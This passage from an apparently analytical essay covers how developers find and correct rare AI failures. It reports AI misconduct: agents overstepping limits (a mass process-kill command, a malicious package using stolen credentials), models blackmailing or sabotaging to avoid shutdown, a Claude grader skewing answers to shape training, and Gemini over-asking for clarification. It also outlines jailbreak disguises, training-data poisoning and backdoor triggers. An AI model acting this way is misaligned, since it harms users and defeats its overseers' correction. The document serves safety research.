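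The researchers checked the system on videos of kitchen robots whose failures experts had already explained. The system's suggested cause matched the experts' explanation in 76% of the simulated videos but only 57% of the real ones. It still recovered all eight of the experts' failure modes from the simulated videos, so grouping seems to work even when a fair number of the explanations are wrong.

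They then applied it to a simulated robot that was learning to move around an office. The collisions fell into groups involving features such as thin protruding objects, blank walls and gaps that were too narrow. They collected 40,000 more training samples, concentrating on places with these features, and the failure rate fell from 46% to 18%. Collecting the same number of samples evenly across the office reduced it less than half as much, to 34%.

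The list of modes also made failures easier to flag. Gupta and colleagues gave the list to a model used to predict collisions from the robot's camera feed. The model's F1 score, which combines recall with the share of flags that are correct, rose from 67.4% to 77.2% in the original building and from 40.5% to 50.0% in a different building.

However, the robot failed in nearly half of its runs, and no grader was needed to confirm a collision. With a language model that fails once in 100 million messages, the developer would first have to find enough failures to see a pattern. A failure mode that has appeared only once would probably end up among the cases that don't fit any group, along with mistaken flags. The experiment shows how much a developer can gain from grouping known failures, but it provides little guidance on how to find failures when they are rare.

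### The harm comes first

A developer who relies on logs learns about a failure after it has happened to someone. Suppose the developer discovers each failure of a certain kind with probability *d*. On average, 1/*d* such failures will happen before the developer discovers one, counting the discovered one. If *d* is 1%, that is 100 failures. A lower failure rate spreads them over a longer time but doesn't reduce their number. More failures will happen while the developer works on a fix.

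This may be acceptable for minor failures, but not for a catastrophe, which the developer needs to prevent from happening even once. Near misses in the logs could give a warning. For example, when commands stopped responding and held up the long-running OpenAI model, it issued another command that would have shut down every process it had permission to stop, but that command timed out before it took effect.

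Developers can reduce the harm by first releasing a model to a small group and watching it closely, as OpenAI did with the long-running model. This raises *d*, but a small group encounters few failures. If the group sends 100,000 messages a day, a failure that occurs once in 100 million messages will appear about once every three years. A limited release is therefore useful mainly for finding common failures that tests missed.

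Stopping the model doesn't always undo what it did. OpenAI quickly withdrew the results its model had posted on GitHub, but other participants in the benchmark had already seen them, and six later record-setting entries cite them. That did little damage, since the results were a real improvement. The malicious package from Claude Mythos 5 did more damage. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.

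### Privacy and changing use

Logs don't cover all use, because many conversations are private. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and excluded temporary chats and traffic from software that other companies build on those models. People may well choose a temporary chat for a sensitive subject, so failures on such subjects could be more common than the logs suggest. The researchers also removed identifying information before analysing the conversations. This protects users but can make a failure harder to confirm. For example, a reviewer can't ask an anonymous user whether the agent had permission to delete a file.

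The way people use a model also changes over time, which makes it harder to tell whether a correction worked. In a typical category, the failure rate varied more from week to week under the same model than it changed from one model to the next. Some of this variation may come from updates that OpenAI made between releases. Either way, if a failure becomes half as common after a fix, the developer can't assume that the fix was responsible.

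For simulation, Williams and colleagues suggest replaying only the most recent conversations, which should be closest to future use. These conversations can't cover requests that people make only once a new model can handle them. Nobody would have asked an older model to work alone for two days, so its logs contain no examples of what goes wrong on the second day.

### Who has the logs

A small developer has fewer failures to learn from, even if its model is as reliable as a large company's. A developer that lets people download its model and run it themselves may receive no logs.

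Researchers outside the companies can use public conversations instead. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested WildChat, a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 that users agreed to make public in return for free access to ChatGPT. They replayed about 100,000 of these conversations with recent OpenAI models and compared the failure rates with those in real use. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the rates predicted from the replays were off by a factor of less than three on average. Williams and colleagues put the average error at 2.44 times, compared with 1.75 times for recent private conversations. With WildChat, they could predict which of two models would fail less often in a given category 63.9% of the time, only slightly better than guessing.

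The public data worked much worse for failures involving agents. In six categories, including lying about tools and misrepresenting finished work, the errors were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. Sheahan and Carroll attribute this to the age and simplicity of the conversations. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were just a greeting.

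Outsiders usually can't see a model's reasoning either. Without it, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

Newer public conversations, especially ones with agents, would probably improve these forecasts, but researchers would still need far more data to find rare failures. Replaying all one million WildChat conversations once would give a researcher about a 1% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 100 million messages.

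## How much correction one failure buys

The *yield* of a failure is how far the failure rate falls when the developer trains the model on it. If yield rises as fast as the cost of finding each failure, the developer still gets the same reduction in the failure rate for each dollar spent.

Rising yield can offset the rising cost of finding failures only for a while. Suppose each confirmed failure lets the developer remove 1% of the failures that remain. Cutting the failure rate tenfold then takes about 230 confirmed failures. If each failure then costs ten times as much to find, the next tenfold cut costs the same only if 23 failures are enough, so each has to remove about 10% of what remains. If the cost per failure keeps rising tenfold after each cut, each failure has to remove about 63% for the third cut, and for the fourth, a single failure would have to cut the rate more than 20,000-fold.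 With the power-law failure modes described earlier, yield falls instead, because each tenfold cut takes ten times as many fixes as the last.

### One example of each kind of attack

Some of the best evidence that one failure can yield a lot of correction comes from jailbreaks, prompts that people write to get around a model's safety training. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested whether a developer could block a whole type of jailbreak after seeing one example of it. They used six types, such as writing the harmful request in a cipher. For each type, a language model summarised the trick in the example, then made 1,000 attempts to write a new variant by applying it to other harmful requests. The researchers then trained a classifier on the variants and on ordinary user requests, so that it could screen each request before the main model answers.

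The success rate of new attacks of the same types fell more than 240-fold, averaged over three main models. The success rate of attacks the researchers had altered, for example by using Morse code instead of a simple letter-shifting cipher, fell more than 15-fold. The system refused slightly more harmless requests than before.

The variants accounted for much of the improvement. Across the familiar and altered attacks combined, 12% succeeded without variants in the training set and about 1.3% succeeded with them. In the test without variants, the researchers repeated the single example until the training set was equally large, so the gain came from variety, not the amount of training.

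At the earlier illustrative price of $3,751 per confirmed failure, six examples would cost about $22,500, which is cheap for a 240-fold reduction. But the experiment favoured large reductions from few examples, because each attack type was a ready-made failure mode with a recognisable trick. Even a filter that only matched patterns in the text cut success on familiar attacks more than 15-fold after one example of each, although it did much worse on altered ones. The museum reply from the first section follows an ordinary question with no such trick, so a developer can't prevent it by blocking the question and has to change how the model answers.

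In 2026, *Rapid Poison* reported that Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards, its stricter protections against misuse, include Rapid Response. It also reported that attackers can corrupt the training data the method generates, causing the classifier to block harmless requests or let attacks through.

Honest mistakes can spread in the same way. If a reviewer wrongly confirms a failure and the developer generates 1,000 variants of it, the result is 1,000 misleading examples. A second review costs little in comparison, and it becomes more worthwhile as the developer generates more variants of each failure.

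Like other corrections that start from deployment logs, rapid response suits failures that do little harm individually, as Peng and colleagues point out.

### Restoring a behaviour and teaching one

Repairing damaged models has given an even higher yield. Customers often fine-tune a model, or train it further on their own data, which can weaken its refusals even when the data are harmless. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) repaired such models with a single example, a request for help bypassing security checks followed by a short refusal. They trained each model on this example ten times. The table shows how often three models complied with harmful requests.

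| Model | Originally | After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples | After one safety example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

The repair also worked after fine-tuning on 1,000 harmful examples, and it hardly affected the models' performance on other tasks.

Mistral's rate fell by 82 percentage points, but 75 of those points only reversed the increase caused by fine-tuning. For Qwen, the figure was 87 of 89 points. This suggests that the original training had taught the models to refuse, the fine-tuning had overridden that behaviour without erasing it, and one example was enough to bring it back. If the example had taught the models to refuse from scratch, there would be no obvious reason for the improvement to stop so close to where each model began.

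Zhang and colleagues' analysis of the training updates fits this explanation. An update can change a model's weights in thousands of independent directions, but when the update came from a safety example, 20 directions accounted for 86% to 95% of its strength, depending on the model. The update from one general refusal also overlapped heavily with the average update from many safety examples. Different refusals therefore change the weights in nearly the same way, and a second one adds little. When the researchers used more examples, safety barely improved and the models got noticeably worse at the task they had been fine-tuned for.

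The choice of example mattered too. The researchers selected their example from 256 candidates. On a damaged Llama-2 model that complied with 95.2% of harmful requests, three general refusals each cut the rate to 0.3% or less. A refusal to write malware left it at 16.4%, and a refusal to give personalised financial advice left it at 15.2%.

It isn't obvious whether correcting a rare failure is more like restoring a behaviour or teaching one. An assistant that lies about its tools in one of 480 replies can clearly be honest about them, so perhaps it only needs a reminder. But the failure persisted despite the training that made the other 479 replies honest. The requests that Mistral still complied with after the repair are a similar case, since the general refusal it learned didn't extend to them. Another example of the same kind would probably do little, so the developer would need examples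 that show what is different about those requests.

The experiment can't settle this for rare failures, because the test had only 330 harmful requests. Llama complied with none of them, but the rule of three still gives an upper limit of about 0.9% on its compliance rate.

### When more failures stop helping

Yield can also fall within a single round of training. In *PROBELLM*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built a system that writes questions with checkable answers and searches for ones that a chosen model gets wrong. It alternates between trying new topics and varying questions that have already caused failures. With GPT-5.2 writing the questions, each cost 5 to 10 cents on average. The 12 models they tested got between 31% and 90% of the questions wrong, depending on the model and subject, so a flagged failure cost at most about 30 cents.

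The researchers then trained two models on these failures. Scores on a separate set of error-prone questions rose as the training set grew to 150 to 200 failures. After that the gains shrank, and with still more failures the scores fell slightly. Scores on general benchmarks stayed about the same.

Huang and colleagues suggest that the models learned narrow patterns because the extra failures were too similar. Their other results make this plausible. For the four models whose failures they describe in most detail, the system found 10 to 19 groups of similar failures, averaging 11 to 14 failures each. A couple of hundred failures would therefore probably include several from each group, and further ones would mostly repeat them. Since 200 failures cost only $60 at 30 cents each, a developer in this position is limited by the supply of new failure modes rather than by money.

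For robots, correcting a failure can take more work than finding it. In *FailPoint-X*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) collected 629 failures of a robot-control model on simulated tasks such as putting a book on a shelf. One person marked the interval in which each failure began. For 240 of the failures, the same person then took control at ten different moments in that interval, each time steering the robot until it finished the task, which produced 2,400 successful recoveries. The marking took 5.4 hours. The steering took 14 hours, or roughly four minutes for each of the 240 failures. These figures leave out other time spent on collection.

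The researchers trained the model to imitate nearly all of these recoveries. On the three easier difficulty levels, it then recovered from 51.9% of failures it hadn't seen before. A copy given the same amount of extra training on ordinary demonstrations instead recovered from 22.5%. But when the robot started tasks from the beginning, its success rate fell from 43.9% to 14.0%, partly because the model copied the person's slower movements and often ran out of time. When the researchers mixed ordinary demonstrations into the training, the success rate fell only to 27.5%, but the recovery rate also dropped, to 45.3%.

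The yield was therefore high in situations where the robot had already gone wrong, but negative for whole tasks. A developer who tested the model only on its old kinds of failure would have concluded that the training had worked. The result comes from one model, one operator and one training run per method, so the loss may be larger or smaller on other robots.

Li and colleagues also tried a method that learned from the failed attempts as well as the recoveries. With it, the robot recovered 53.5% of the time, which is not clearly better than the 51.9% from learning from recoveries alone. In this case, the failed attempts added little or nothing to what the robot learned from the recoveries.

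### When nearly every attempt succeeds

Many developers train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own attempts and a grader scores them. One popular method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO).

1. The model attempts the same prompt several times, for example 16.
2. The grader gives each attempt 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. Each attempt's *advantage* is its score minus the group's average score.
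4. The update makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely.

If 15 of the 16 attempts are right, each right one has an advantage of 1/16 and the wrong one has −15/16. If all 16 are right, every advantage is zero, which caused the stall described in the first section that Kim, Shrestha and colleagues overcame.

If each attempt fails independently with probability *p*, the chance that a group of 16 contains at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>16</sup>.

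| Failure rate | Groups with at least one failure | Attempts per group with a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 81% | 20 |
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 108 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% | 1,008 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.16% | 10,008 |

When failures are rare, the last column is almost exactly 1/*p*, as in random sampling, so premise 1 also applies during the training run.

Groups without a useful comparison are common even when failures aren't especially rare. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) derives the general formula, which also counts groups in which every attempt is wrong. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) reports one training run of Qwen3.5-9B on GSM8K's school mathematics problems in which 69% of the groups of four attempts were all right or all wrong.

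A developer can easily overlook the problem because training stalls while accuracy is high, as *Too Correct to Learn* (2026) points out. The usual charts can look fine after learning has stopped, so *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026) advises developers to record the share of groups without contrast from the first step.

Safety training can stall in the same way. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), a model trained with GRPO learned nothing from a set of 30 prompts, but it did learn when the researchers enlarged the set to 1,000. With the smaller set, training returned to each prompt about 80 times, and the model could refuse a harmful request well in all eight attempts, which left nothing to compare. This explanation is likely but unconfirmed, because the researchers didn't measure how often the eight attempts lacked contrast.

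Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, needed only one prompt, because they supplied the right answer. A model can learn from a written answer whether or not it fails during training, but someone has to know what to write and which prompt to write it for.

### Getting more from the failures that remain

The simplest remedy is to throw away groups without contrast. *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes a method called DAPO that does this and samples new groups in their place. Every update then has a training signal, but the developer still has to generate the discarded attempts. At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, that means sampling about 63 groups of 16 for each one kept. Another method, GRESO, avoids some of this sampling by predicting which prompts will give groups without contrast and skipping them.

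Skipping prompts that the model appears to solve every time saves a lot of computing, but it also ends the search for any rare failures that remain on them. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) notes that prompts the model consistently solves disappear from later sampling. With groups of eight attempts, a prompt that the model fails once in 1,000 attempts produces no failures in more than 99% of groups.

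A developer can also spend more of the training on prompts that the model solves about half the time. The expected strength of the update is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the failure rate, so it is largest at *p* = 0.5. It is about 25 times smaller than that at a failure rate of 1 in 100, and about 250 times smaller at 1 in 1,000. In *Prompt Replay*, Baroian and Berger (2026) stored prompts that the model had solved between 25% and 75% of the time and drew up to three quarters of each batch from them, with the model making new attempts each time. Accuracy rose faster at first than with ordinary training, but then levelled off, and ordinary training caught up. They attribute this to overly aggressive settings.

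A third remedy is to give a rare failure more weight when it appears. Some versions of GRPO divide each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores. If seven of eight attempts are right, this gives the wrong one an advantage of −2.65 and each right one only 0.38. Pang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Variance*, build on this effect by training on just two prompts at a time, an easy one that the model gets wrong about once in eight attempts and a hard one that it gets right about once in eight. With this method, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 97% of the problems on the AMC23 mathematics test at least once in 64 attempts, compared with 94% when the two prompts were chosen because their results varied a lot during training. On AIME 2025, it solved 22.2% of the problems at least once in eight attempts, compared with 16.8%, but the candidates for the hard prompt came from that same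 test.

These gains also call for caution because they come from a model in the Qwen2.5-Math family. Baroian and Berger found that models in this family can improve even when the rewards are meaningless, and they advise against relying on it alone to judge a training method. Pang and colleagues report similar gains on one other model, also from this family.

Extra weight on each failure can't make up for falling failure rates. In a group of 16 with one failure, dividing by the standard deviation makes the failure's advantage about four times as large, from −0.94 to −3.87. That factor depends only on the size of the group and the number of failures in it. If the failure rate drops tenfold, a tenth as many groups contain a failure, and each failure still gets the same extra weight. Pang and colleagues also select prompts that fail about once in eight attempts, so they haven't tested the method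 on failures that would be rare for a deployed model.

*What Broke & Why* suggests a reward with more than two values, so that the grader can rank several acceptable answers. This produces contrast in almost every group, but the contrast may be unrelated to failures. If all 16 replies about the museum are honest, the model might learn to prefer the shortest or most polite reply, which would not keep it from inventing a search.

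### When the grader's mistakes outnumber the model's

The developer in the earlier price calculation paid someone to review every flag. Reinforcement learning usually skips this review, and the model learns directly from the grader's flags. Washbourne, Iyer and colleagues (2026) describe the consequences for a small reasoning model from the company Zyphra in *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report*. They write that when a model can solve almost everything in its training set, small grading errors can dominate what is left to learn from, and progress often stops. They could usually trace such a plateau to prompts that were too easy or practically impossible, or to flaws in the grader or data, such as incomplete tests for code.

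Suppose the model fails on 1 in 1,000 attempts, and the grader catches every failure but also marks 5 correct answers as wrong in every 1,000 attempts. Five of every six penalties are then for correct answers. Dividing by the standard deviation amplifies these false penalties as much as the real ones.

The damage from a grader's mistakes depends on whether they follow a pattern. If the mistakes are random, the false penalties mostly cancel out over many updates and only slow training down. If the grader always rejects correct answers written as fractions, the model will learn to avoid fractions. A developer who sees the score go up may not notice, since the same grader produces the score.

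Having people check the flags would be affordable for mathematics problems, but slow. The reasoning part of ZAYA1-8B's training had 1,480 updates, each with 128 prompts and 16 attempts per prompt, for about 3 million attempts in total. At the rates above, the grader would flag about 18,000 of them, of which only 3,000 would be real failures. Reviewing every flag at a dollar each would cost $18,000, but training would have to pause at each update while people did the reviews. A developer could instead review a sample of flags to find and fix the grader's systematic mistakes.

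### Harder tasks

Another way to restore the signal is to make the tasks harder. Washbourne and colleagues trained ZAYA1-8B on 400 kinds of automatically generated problems with adjustable difficulty. They began each kind at a level where the model solved about half the problems. When more than 70% of the attempts in a group at the current level succeeded, the difficulty rose by one level, and when none did, it fell by one. Between the main stages of training, they also retested the model on their other problems and removed those that had become too easy for it.

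Beliaev (2026), in *Max Out GRPO Signal*, makes problems easier when the model almost never solves them. He gives the model the beginning of a correct solution, adjusts how much of the solution he gives during training so that about half the attempts succeed, and finally withdraws the help. With the same amount of computing, this more than doubled a very small model's accuracy on hard mathematics problems compared with ordinary GRPO. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues made easy problems harder by starting the model partway into its own wrong attempts.

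These methods keep the model learning, but training on harder tasks doesn't necessarily correct its rare failures on easy ones. Suppose 99% of users' questions are easy and the model fails on 1 in 1,000 of them, while 1% are hard and it fails on half of those. The overall failure rate is about 6 in 1,000, and hard questions cause most of the failures. If training on hard questions reduces their failure rate to 5% but doesn't change the rate on easy ones, the overall rate falls to about 1.5 in 1,000, and easy questions cause two thirds of the remaining failures. Even if the model never failed on hard questions, the overall rate would be about 1 in 1,000.

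The training might also improve the easy answers, because a model that learns to check its work on hard problems may check it on easy ones too. But getting better at olympiad mathematics won't necessarily stop a model from sometimes misreading a museum's holiday timetable.

Baroian and Berger warn that a model trained only on problems of medium difficulty could get worse at easy ones, because nothing penalises it for forgetting how to solve them. They therefore always kept at least a quarter of each batch for prompts from the full training set. A large loss of ability can show up fairly quickly on those prompts, but if a failure happens once in 1,000 attempts, only 1.6% of their groups of attempts would contain an example to learn from.

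## Correction that needs no observed failure

Premise 4 is that only observed failures can drive further correction. If that is wrong, a developer could keep improving a model after its failures had become too rare to find. Researchers have proposed training a model on the reasons behind a standard, on examples generated from a written rule, or to lower its estimated probability of failure.

### Teaching reasons

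In 2025, Anthropic reported that AI models from several companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe how Anthropic tried to correct this in its own models. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 on scenarios that gave it a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, and it did so in 22% of runs on average.

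The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which an assistant resisted the temptation, which reduced the rate only to 15%. They then generated new responses while giving the model extra instructions, such as to oppose deception and leave final decisions to people, and deleted the instructions before training. The assistant behaved well in both sets of responses, but it explained its ethical reasoning more often in the second. Training on the second set reduced the rate to about 3%.

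In another set of training data, users asked for advice about their own dilemmas, and the assistant faced no temptations itself. In one conversation, a security engineer for a power grid asks how far automated defences should act without human approval, and Claude discusses what the decision depends on and who should make it.

| Training data | Tokens | Harmful actions in the tests |
|---|---|---|
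| None | 0 | 22% |
| Temptation scenarios, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Temptation scenarios, good behaviour with ethical reasoning | 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users about their dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice worked as well as the largest set of temptation scenarios and used about a 28th as much text. It also did better on a broader automated assessment of the model's behaviour. This is evidence against premise 3 as well as premise 4, because advice about a power grid has little in common with blackmail.

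The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. In the last step of preparing it, Claude compared each answer with the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave, and rewrote the answer to fit. Without this step, the rate was 19%, hardly better than with no training.

### Teaching principles before behaviour

Developers normally pretrain a model on a vast amount of text and then fine-tune it on example conversations. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers et al., 2026) adds a stage between the two, called *midtraining*, which trains the model on synthetic documents that discuss its Model Spec. A Model Spec, like Claude's constitution, describes how the model should behave and why.

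These documents affect what the model learns from later examples. In one experiment, two copies of Llama 3.1-8B trained on different documents and then learned the same preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. The copy whose documents explained the preferences by affordability went on to prefer affordable art and transport. The copy whose documents explained them by pro-American values took more pro-American positions on politics.

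In a more serious test, a company's email agent discovers it may be replaced and could leak data or endanger an employee to prevent this. Midtraining followed by fine-tuning on simple conversations cut the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning alone, on conversations that included the model's reasoning, left the rates at 48% and 14%.

Midtraining also reduced the amount of fine-tuning data models needed to do equally well. The reduction was about 40-fold for Qwen2.5-32B. For Qwen3-32B, it was about 60-fold when the examples left out the model's reasoning and 10-fold when they included it. If every example had to come from a confirmed failure, a 40-fold reduction would offset a 40-fold fall in the failure rate, but not any further fall. With the most data and with reasoning included, Qwen3-32B took almost no harmful actions even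 without midtraining, so the test could no longer show a benefit.

Other teams have had mixed results. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* reports that example conversations improved Gemini 3 Flash on all four tests of unfamiliar situations, and that midtraining helped on most. But the team spent many weeks getting midtraining to work. Its early midtrained models could list the desired traits without reliably showing them in conversation.

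OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes an experiment that trained a model similar to o4-mini on about 230,000 documents in which fictional AIs behave well. The effect mostly disappeared after the model learned to reason about mathematics and code. On realistic agent tasks, the model did no better than a copy trained on stories of AIs behaving badly. But Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of training on documents about Claude's constitution lasted through reinforcement learning. Their reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, which may explain part of the difference. OpenAI also used stories about AIs in general, which may teach less than documents about the model's own principles.

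Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, looked for conditions under which midtraining fails. Their models assigned crews to trading voyages and could either follow a fictional charter that shares out the work or pick the cheapest crew. After midtraining on the charter, GLM-4.5-Air was trained on 8,192 examples in which both approaches gave the same answer. It then followed the charter in 90% of cases where the two conflicted. When 164 of the examples, or 2%, favoured the cheapest crew over the charter, it followed the charter in 13% of those cases.

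If a developer combines principles with corrections from failures, and reviewers keep confirming the same kind of false flag, a small share of bad examples might undo much of what the model learned from the principles.

Baines and colleagues also tested rules that the fine-tuning examples never demonstrated. Midtraining raised the share of choices that followed these rules from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air, but only from 26% to 37% in Gemma 3 27B. The gain shrank when the researchers replaced documents that showed the rules in action with general descriptions. Nobody can write a demonstration for a failure nobody has thought of, so the smaller gain from general descriptions is probably the better guide to how much midtraining would help with such failures. These results come mainly from one invented setting, usually with one training run per condition.

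### Tests built from known failures

Kutasov and colleagues corrected blackmail without training on examples of it, but they already knew about the behavior. To generate the advice conversations, they told a model that Claude was willing to take extreme action to advance its interests and asked which principles in the constitution were relevant. They also compared many versions of the training data using the blackmail test and similar tests. Li and colleagues likewise wrote their Model Spec to address self-preservation, the behavior their test measured.

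These experiments show that a developer can correct a known failure mode without training on examples of it. They are weaker evidence about failure modes that nobody has found. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their tests cover a limited set of failures and can't rule out others.

They say that Anthropic has applied these methods to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. Lynch and colleagues searched deliberately and still found other failures in later Claude models. In one experiment, Claude read transcripts in which another model refused an instruction, such as one to help maintain a surveillance system, and had to judge whether the model had followed it. The right answer was always "no". When the researchers told Claude Opus 4.8 that developers would use "no" answers to discourage such refusals in future models, it answered wrongly 74.4% of the time. Its error rate was 3.3%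 when they told it that developers would discourage whatever it marked as "yes".

A stricter definition of following an instruction raised Opus 4.8's accuracy to 92.2%. But developers use models like this as graders, and a grader that changes its answers to influence training is a serious problem for any correction loop. Claude often gave ethical reasons for the wrong answer, so teaching a model ethical reasons might cause some failures while correcting others, though the experiment can't show whether it did. Models from other companies were wrong much less often, but all the transcripts involved subjects that Claude models tend to treat as morally important.

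Google DeepMind's team wrote conversations in which Gemini asked for clarification, to teach it not to guess what users wanted. Each conversation looked reasonable by itself, but after training on them, Gemini asked for clarification even when the question was "What is 1+1?"

### Examples written from a rule

A developer can also write down what a system must not do and have a model generate the examples. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) did this in *Constitutional Classifiers* to stop Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Their rules list forbidden subjects, such as purifying restricted chemicals, and permitted ones, such as school chemistry.

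A model that had not learned to refuse requests wrote questions and answers on both kinds of subject. The researchers then made variants of these by translating them, rewording them and disguising them with known jailbreaks. They also gave a model descriptions of known jailbreak techniques and had it invent new attacks. They used all this text to train one classifier to screen what users write and another to screen Claude's replies as it writes them.

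In a test on chemical weapons that included kinds of attack absent from the training data, Claude with the classifiers blocked 95% of attempts, compared with 14% for Claude alone. The classifiers raised Claude's refusal rate on ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points. They also improved with more generated text and more ways of rewording it, so a developer could strengthen them by spending more on computing, without finding more failures.

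The method still relied on earlier failures. The forbidden subjects came from the written rules, but many of the disguises came from known jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that testers later found disguises the classifiers missed. Some attackers scattered pieces of a harmful request through a computer program. Others had Claude refer to dangerous chemicals as "food flavorings", so its reply looked harmless by itself. Anthropic then trained a classifier to read each reply together with the request, which cut successful attacks by more than half.

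The written rules had covered these requests from the start, but Anthropic needed observed failures to learn that the classifiers couldn't recognise them. The same could happen with the museum assistant. A model could use the rule "never claim a search that didn't happen" to write thousands of examples involving trains, pharmacies and bank balances. These examples would probably help if the assistant had learned a bad habit, but not if the software was ending the assistant's runs before the search tool could start.

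### Lowering an estimated probability

Wu and Hilton propose training a model to lower the estimated probability of a failure. If the estimate comes from importance sampling, this amounts to adversarial training. The estimate can also come from *activation extrapolation*, which uses the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) on ordinary inputs to predict how often they would take values that cause the failure. This method works even if the failure has never been observed.

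Suppose a model fails only when two things go wrong inside it at the same time, and each goes wrong on one input in 10,000. In 65,000 random inputs, a developer would see each problem six or seven times but almost certainly never both together. If the problems are independent, the developer can multiply their rates to estimate that the model fails on one input in 100 million.

Wu and Hilton's main extrapolation method uses the same idea.

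1. Run the model on *n* random inputs and record its activations just before it chooses a token.
2. Split each record into two parts: how far it points in a direction that favours the rare token, and everything else.
3. Assume that the two parts are independent, and combine each part from every record with the other part from every record. This gives *n*<sup>2</sup> artificial records.
4. Calculate what share of the artificial records would produce the rare token.

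With 65,536 inputs, this gives about 4.3 billion artificial records.

The researchers tested their methods on very small language models, with one to four layers, and on tokens that appeared in between one in 100,000 and one in a billion inputs. They learned the true probabilities by running each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs. With only about 65,000 model runs per method, importance sampling was more accurate than activation extrapolation, and both were more accurate than random sampling.

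Wu and Hilton still value activation extrapolation because it could reduce failures that no search has found. They give the example of a model that applies SHA-256, a standard cryptographic function, to its input text. Finding a text that produces a chosen output is infeasible, but one can estimate the probability of that output by treating the function as random.

They didn't try training a model to lower such an estimate. One danger is that the training could break the assumption of independence. The estimate would then drop while the model failed as often as before.

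Defining the failure is also difficult. The rare output in these experiments was a single token, which a simple filter could block. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, from the Alignment Research Center, where Wu and Hilton did this work, mentions a "catastrophe detector" that would judge whether a proposed action causes large-scale harm. Any estimate would include the detector's false alarms. If these outnumbered real catastrophes, training would mostly teach the model to avoid false alarms.

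### Situations that nobody can construct

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed relaxed adversarial training, in which a searcher only has to describe a dangerous input. *Latent Adversarial Training* explains that the searcher can look for distributions of inputs or something more general.

For example, a model might misbehave only after seeing the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has publicly factored. A searcher would describe this situation, and an overseer, possibly a stronger model, would estimate how likely it is to arise in use and how likely the model is to misbehave if it does. Training would penalise the model by the product of the two probabilities.

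The overseer has to predict what the model would do in a situation that nobody can test. This probably requires understanding the model's internal workings much better than researchers do now.

Researchers have tested a more practical relative of this idea. In latent adversarial training, an adversary changes the model's activations instead of its input. Let *f* be the early layers of the model, *g* the later ones, *x* an input, *y* the correct answer and *δ* the adversary's change to the activations. For each example, the adversary looks for the change that does the most harm,

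max loss(*g*(*f*(*x*) + *δ*), *y*), with the size of *δ* at most *ε*,

and training adjusts the model to make this worst loss smaller. Nobody has to find an input that would produce the altered activations, and for some of them no such input exists.

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, tested the method on kinds of attack absent from training and on hidden triggers they had planted in the models. They scored each method on robustness and ordinary accuracy together. On images, the improvement was 68% larger than with ordinary adversarial training, both for new attacks and for triggers made of small patches, but only 1.5% larger for triggers made of natural features. On Redwood's injury data, the advantage was about 1%. In some tests on a language model, both kinds of training made the hidden triggers more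 effective. The method can therefore correct failures that nobody has found, but the gains on text were small and unreliable.

### Correcting and verifying

Premise 4 is doubtful as a claim about training, but a developer still has to check that a correction worked. Kutasov and colleagues could compare their training data easily because Claude Sonnet 4 failed so often. A developer needs about 500 runs of each model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between failure rates of 22% and 15%. If the rates were 22 and 15 in 100,000, it would take about 600,000 runs of each. By the rule of three, showing that a failure rate is below one in a million takes three million runs without a failure.

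Anthropic's newer classifiers add only about 1% to computing costs and refuse 0.05% of harmless queries, but testing them took more than 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, in which testers found one serious vulnerability. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) adds that no attack got answers to all eight target questions that were as detailed as an unprotected model's. If the attempts were independent, one success in 198,000 is consistent with a true rate from about 1 in 35,000 to 1 in 8 million. Repeating the same test on an improved version would probably not show whether it was ten times safer.

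A developer can't avoid this effort by asking the model about its principles. Baines and colleagues found that the model that followed the charter 90% of the time endorsed it in ordinary conversation about as often as the model that followed it 13% of the time.

Activation extrapolation might one day let a developer verify a correction without seeing a failure. But Wu and Hilton needed 4.3 billion runs of each small model to check how accurate their estimates were. For an agent that costs $2 per run, the same check would cost about $8.6 billion.

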